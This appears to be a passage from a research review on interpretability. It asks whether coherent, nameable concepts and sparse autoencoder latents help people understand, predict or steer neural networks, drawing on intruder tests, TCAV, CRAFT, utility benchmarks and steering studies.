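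Most participants identified "branches" and "water", but their predictions had average correlations of only 0.51 and 0.63 with the actual scores. Gemma, a language model that worked from captions of the patches instead of the images, reached 0.66 and 0.88.

Some of the difficulty came from distinguishing medium from high activation, which one participant reported being unable to do. This cannot explain the whole result. Suppose a latent is inactive in eight patches, moderately active in four and highly active in four. A participant who marks the right eight patches as active but calls them all "high" would still have a correlation of 0.90. Participants must therefore also have misjudged which patches the latent was active in.

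The results for images without any activation suggest the same conclusion. In six of the 20 new images, the latent had a score of zero in every patch. Only seven participants recognised all or nearly all of these, and they had given more detailed descriptions than the others. The name "branches" may be correct but too broad if the latent responds only to branches with a certain texture or shape.

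The study is too small to show how common this is. The researchers began with 21 participants and removed those whose descriptions of both latents were missing or very vague, leaving 16. Removing them probably raised the average scores. The study also used only two latents, both with easily recognised subjects, so it is weak evidence about the thousands of others in the autoencoder.

Language models make similar mistakes when they name latents. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to write better explanations, gives two examples from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of latents. The catalogue described one latent as responding to web development instructions, but texts written to fit that description did not activate it at all. It described another as responding to third-person singular verbs, but that latent responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. People shown the top-activating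 examples might well have accepted this description, because "Hates" is a third-person singular verb.

The second example also suggests a remedy. Researchers can ask someone who has seen only the name to write or find new examples, and then measure whether those examples activate the latent. This test is especially useful for large autoencoders. *FADE* (2025), which evaluates descriptions of latents with four measures, finds that a slightly inaccurate description may still work for a latent in a small autoencoder but fail for the corresponding latent in a larger one, because the latent in the larger autoencoder represents a narrower concept.

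### Real patterns that raters miss

The opposite error is to reject a latent that responds to something real. *FADE* describes a latent for line breaks that scored poorly because preprocessing had removed line breaks from the texts used to write its description. Human raters would likewise see no pattern if a questionnaire displayed every passage as a single paragraph.

In other cases the pattern is visible, but raters lack the knowledge to recognise it. If a latent responds to an early sign of pneumonia on chest X-rays, most people will see five similar grey images and guess, while radiologists might find every intruder. Giving the same items to experts and lay raters would show whether lack of expertise is the obstacle. Researchers can also compare a latent with existing records, as Jedryszek and Crook did for one that responded preferentially to zinc-binding sites but failed their intruder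 test.

Some patterns may be unfamiliar even to experts. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may score poorly because they develop "superhuman" features, which help with a task but make little sense to people. Their results fit this idea but do not test it, since a latent with no consistent pattern would also score poorly.

Researchers could tell the two apart by revealing the correct answer after each item and then testing raters on new examples. If accuracy rises, the raters have learned to recognise a regularity, even if they still have no word for it. If it stays at chance, they may need more practice or a different display. For instance, a latent might respond to faint traces of image compression that would be invisible at normal size but obvious with increased contrast.

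## Does a coherent, nameable concept explain what the network does?

Intruder and meaning tests measure only whether people understand a concept. The network may not rely on a concept that raters have understood correctly, as with the asphalt in the police van photographs. A concept can also matter to the network without helping people predict what it will do with the next image. Researchers have to alter the concept and observe the output to find out whether the network uses it, and collect people's predictions to find out whether it helps them predict the network.

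### Adding and removing concepts

In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues ranked the concepts of each class using TCAV, an existing importance score. TCAV shifts the activations of each image of the class slightly towards those of the concept's examples. The score is the share of images for which this shift makes the network favour the class more strongly.

To check the ranking, the researchers looked for two sets of concepts. The smallest sufficient set is the fewest concepts the network needs to predict the class, and the smallest destroying set is the fewest whose removal makes the network get the class wrong. They cut 1,000 photographs into segments and assigned each segment to the concept with the most similar examples. They then added or removed the concepts one at a time, starting with the most important.

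With only the top five concepts, the network reached about 80% of its original accuracy. Without these five, it misclassified more than 80% of the photographs it had classified correctly. Some of these errors may have occurred because photographs with pieces missing look unlike the training images. For comparison, the researchers also added and removed concepts in random order.

In another experiment, researchers scattered examples of a class's four most important concepts over a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network classified more than 80% of these images correctly, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. It often recognized "zebra" from loose pieces of zebra skin. Some important concepts were less obvious. For "basketball", the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball, and 48 of the 50 training images they inspected contained a jersey.

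Fel and colleagues avoid leaving gaps in the image by editing activations instead of pixels. CRAFT represents each crop as a mixture of concepts, so they multiply the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuild the activations and pass them through the rest of the network. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index,

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y),

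where Y is the network's output and Mᵢ is the concept's multiplier. The index is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when only this multiplier varies. If Y = 3M₁ + M₂, for example, the first concept has an index of 0.9 and the second has an index of 0.1. A concept that does not affect Y has an index of 0, however clear its examples are. In tests on more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in order of their Sobol indices changed the output faster than removing them in TCAV's order.

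### Why a coherent concept can be irrelevant

Coherence depends on how a layer represents the examples, while importance depends on what the later layers do with that representation. Suppose a layer has one direction for asphalt and another for lettering, and the later layers calculate the police van score as

score = 0 × asphalt + 2 × lettering.

Reducing the asphalt value from 5 to 0 leaves the score unchanged because its weight is 0, while reducing the lettering value from 3 to 0 lowers the score by 6 because its weight is 2. Patches of asphalt can still form a tight cluster, because the clustering algorithm uses the values in the layer, not these weights. The network may represent asphalt because it helps to recognise some of the other 999 classes.

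Sparse autoencoders have the same problem, since they learn to reproduce everything in the activations, whether or not it affects the output. Researchers often look for relevant latents by checking which ones are active when a behaviour occurs. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) points out that scores based on this rank latents but don't predict how much editing a latent would change the output.

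Latents that respond to a single word are among the easiest to name. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) set such latents to zero and measured the effect on the word's logit, the score from which a language model calculates the word's probability. The logit fell significantly in 178 of the 208 layers they tested, so these latents generally affect the output.

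The size of the effect varied widely, though. Among latents for numbers, 58% changed the logit by more than 0.1, or about a 10% change in the word's odds. Only 13% of latents for ordinary nouns did so, although a latent for "table" is as easy to name as one for "seven". The effect also depended on how researchers had trained the autoencoder. With the LlamaScope family, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96% to 98% of the time, apparently because other parts of the representation made up for the loss. Deletions had a more lasting effect with two other families, even on the same language model.

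### Predicting the network's decisions

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, introduced a benchmark for how much explanations help people predict a network's output. In each of three rounds, participants study five images with the network's predictions and explanations, then predict its output for seven new images. The new images come without explanations, because an explanation might give the answer away. Other participants do the same task without ever seeing explanations.

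The utility score compares the two groups:

utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them,

averaged over the three sessions. A score of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the network, even when the network is wrong.

The benchmark has three tasks. In the first, the network is supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves but relies on the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it distinguishes two plant families by their leaves, which untrained people find difficult. In the third, it often confuses red foxes with kit foxes. In the first and third tasks, the network is wrong on half of the images, so participants can't do well just by recognising the animal.

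Fel and colleagues used this benchmark to compare CRAFT and ACE with heatmaps that show which parts of an image influenced a prediction. The table gives participants' average accuracy, with the utility score in brackets.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% (1.00) | 75.2% (1.00) | 59.9% (1.00) |
| Best heatmap method for the task | 82.5% (1.34) | 85.0% (1.13) | 60.0% (1.00) |
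| ACE | 71.0% (1.15) | 78.6% (1.05) | 47.0% (0.78) |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8% (1.38) | 84.6% (1.12) | 52.8% (0.88) |
| CRAFT, concepts and heatmaps | 94.5% (1.53) | 86.1% (1.15) | 52.2% (0.87) |

The full version of CRAFT also shows where each concept appears in an image, so it is fairest to compare ACE with the version that shows only concepts. That version still did better than ACE on all three tasks.

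Utility scores from different tasks are hard to compare because the maximum depends on the baseline. Perfect accuracy would give a score of 1.62 for the dogs and 1.33 for the leaves. Correcting for the baseline as we would for guessing shows that the full version of CRAFT closed 86% of the gap between baseline and perfect accuracy for the dogs and 44% for the leaves. ACE closed 24% for the dogs and 14% for the leaves.

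For the foxes, both methods made people's predictions worse. With two possible answers, random guessing would give 50% accuracy and a utility of 0.83, so ACE's explanations left participants with no useful idea of what the network would do. If ACE's group had about 30 people, as in the original benchmark, the 13-point difference from the baseline would be hard to attribute to chance.

The 2021 study offers a possible reason. Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps helped less when the important regions of the two classes looked alike. They suspected that people needed to know which feature the network used as well as where it was in the image. Concepts are supposed to provide this information, but "pointed ear" is little help if the foxes in both classes have pointed ears and the network tells them apart by a slight difference in ear shape. A concept can be coherent, easy to name and important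 to the network but still too coarse to predict the network's decisions.

### Intruder scores and utility

ACE scored 99% in its own intruder test but fell below the no-explanation baseline on the fox task. This suggests that highly coherent concepts don't necessarily help people predict what a network will do, but the two studies were very different. The intruder test used 15 concepts from Inception-V3, while the fox task used ResNet50 and two classes that it often confuses. ACE's concepts for the foxes may also have been less coherent than the 15 in the intruder test, and the raters were different people.

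CRAFT's results also don't show that less coherent concepts are more useful. Lay raters found only 61% of the intruders in its concepts, and its utility was higher than ACE's on every task, but the intruders in CRAFT's test were much harder to find. A proper test would measure coherence and utility for the same concepts, preferably with separate groups of raters so that practice on one task does not affect the other.

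An explanation may also fail to help people even when there is evidence that it reflects the network's workings. In the 2021 study, some of the heatmap methods that did best in removal tests were among the least useful to participants.

### When a language model makes the predictions

Because utility studies need many participants, some researchers have a language model make the predictions instead. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations improved these predictions only slightly, because the language model could often solve the task by itself. On several datasets, the model matched the classifier on more than 70% of the texts when it knew only the task and the class names.

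The classifier had mislabeled half of these texts, so a language model that always gave the correct label would match it only 50% of the time. To match it 70% of the time, a model must reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's errors. The language model evidently makes many of the same mistakes without having learned anything about the classifier.

Explanations of very different quality can lead to the same score. In one test, the classifier assigned biographies to "dentist", "physician" or "surgeon". One method explained "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth". Another listed academic words such as "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against "dentist". Both methods had an average score of 0.712.

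Researchers can hide the class names by replacing them with labels such as "Class 0". Poché and colleagues show that this introduces another shortcut. They made a dummy explanation in which every concept was the name of a class, so the explanation for "Class 0" might be "surgeon". It outperformed all the real methods. These concepts would be easy to name, but they only give the class name behind each label and contain no information about how the classifier works.

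### Do interpretable autoencoders steer better?

Researchers steer a language model towards a concept by increasing the activation of the corresponding latent while the model generates text. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether more interpretable sparse autoencoders are better for steering. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity.

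Their interpretability score came from an automated detection test, based on written descriptions of the latents. For steering, a language model rated from 0 to 2 how well the text included the concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and read fluently (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

which is taken as 0 if any of the ratings is 0. A text that just repeats the concept's name therefore scores nothing.

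The rank correlation between interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If we ignore ties, the more interpretable autoencoder of a pair also steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was higher, at 0.54, among the sparsest autoencoders. Topic models tested in 2009 showed a sharper conflict, as models that fitted the documents better tended to have lower intruder scores.

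Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next word. Steering improved considerably, but the improvement was unrelated to interpretability (correlation −0.07). They conclude that the link between interpretability and utility disappears for the most effective latents. However, they measured the percentage improvement instead of the final steering score. If one autoencoder improves from 0.10 to 0.20 and a more interpretable one from 0.20 to 0.40, both improve by 100%, but the more interpretable one still steers twice as well.

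Individual latents show more directly that understanding and steering don't always go together. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) calculated two scores for each latent. The input score is the share of its top-activating words that are also among the 20 words its direction promotes most. The output score measures how much strengthening the latent raises the probability of those 20 words.

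One latent responded strongly to "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was close to zero. Strengthening it moderately did not make the model write about the concept, and strengthening it further made the model repeat "school". Another latent promoted "hair" and had an output score of 0.81. Strengthening it by the right amount made the model write fluent sentences about hair. Its input score was 0, meaning that none of its top-activating words were among the words it promoted. If raters named this latent from its top-activating examples, they might choose a reasonable name that had nothing to do with hair.

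Arad and colleagues found that few latents in the two language models they studied had both high input scores and high output scores. High input scores were common in early layers, and high output scores in later ones. Discarding latents with low output scores improved steering two- to threefold. This is a good reason to test a latent's effect before using it, however clear its examples are.

### Is coherence at least a precondition?

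Defenders of intruder tests can reply that people have to understand a concept before they can use it, so it makes sense to check coherence first and discard concepts that fail. They can add that coherence checks were never meant to replace tests of importance or utility.

This is convincing for explanations that consist of examples or names. If a researcher says that a network relies on a group of patches, and nobody can see what the patches have in common, people learn very little from the explanation. Ghorbani and colleagues also report that the few incoherent concepts they noticed were never among the five most important for any class. But this may be partly because TCAV needs a direction that the examples share, and a mixed group may lack a clear one even if some of its members matter a great deal to the network.

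The network can rely on a pattern that nobody recognises, so the concepts it uses need not be coherent. People can also sometimes control or predict a network without a coherent concept. An engineer can choose a latent for steering by its effect on the output, without looking at its top-activating examples. In the husky task, the best heatmaps helped participants more than ACE's concepts did, although heatmaps don't group examples into concepts. Discarding every concept that fails an intruder test is reasonable when the goal is an explanation people can read, but it could remove useful latents when the goal is steering.

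### Generalisations and misrepresentations

Even when people need a concept's examples to be somewhat coherent, more coherence isn't always better. If a network has learned that anyone on a railway track is in danger, the best examples might show people walking, standing and sitting on the tracks. The variety would show that the network's response doesn't depend on irrelevant details such as posture.

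Müller tested whether people appreciate such variety in her experiment with a simulated railway safety system. For each image, participants labelled the five snippets and rated the system's performance from 0 to 100. The examples in the table are for an image of someone walking on the tracks.

| Type of concept | What the five snippets show | Average rating, all images |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on the tracks | 62.8 |
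| Generalisation | People on the tracks, doing different things | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on the tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation | People walking on, beside or away from the tracks | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People in similar clothes | 31.9 |

Participants rated generalisations lower than precise concepts and about the same as wrong actions. Müller had expected them to rate generalisations as highly as precise concepts and higher than wrong actions. Participants were much stricter about the relation to the tracks, which they considered essential for judging danger.

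Participants may not have noticed the differences in action, since fewer than 40% of their labels mentioned one. Some may also have assumed that a good system should select snippets that are as similar as possible. Their comments on variety within a set were almost always critical. Because Müller made the sets by hand and did not ask participants to predict the system's decisions, the experiment does not show whether generalisations would help people predict a real network.

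The misrepresentation would probably score better on an intruder test. Five people standing on the tracks look more alike than five people doing different things there, so an intruder would be easier to spot among them. A researcher who chose concepts by their intruder scores could therefore pick the set that shows the wrong action over the one that shows what makes the situation dangerous.
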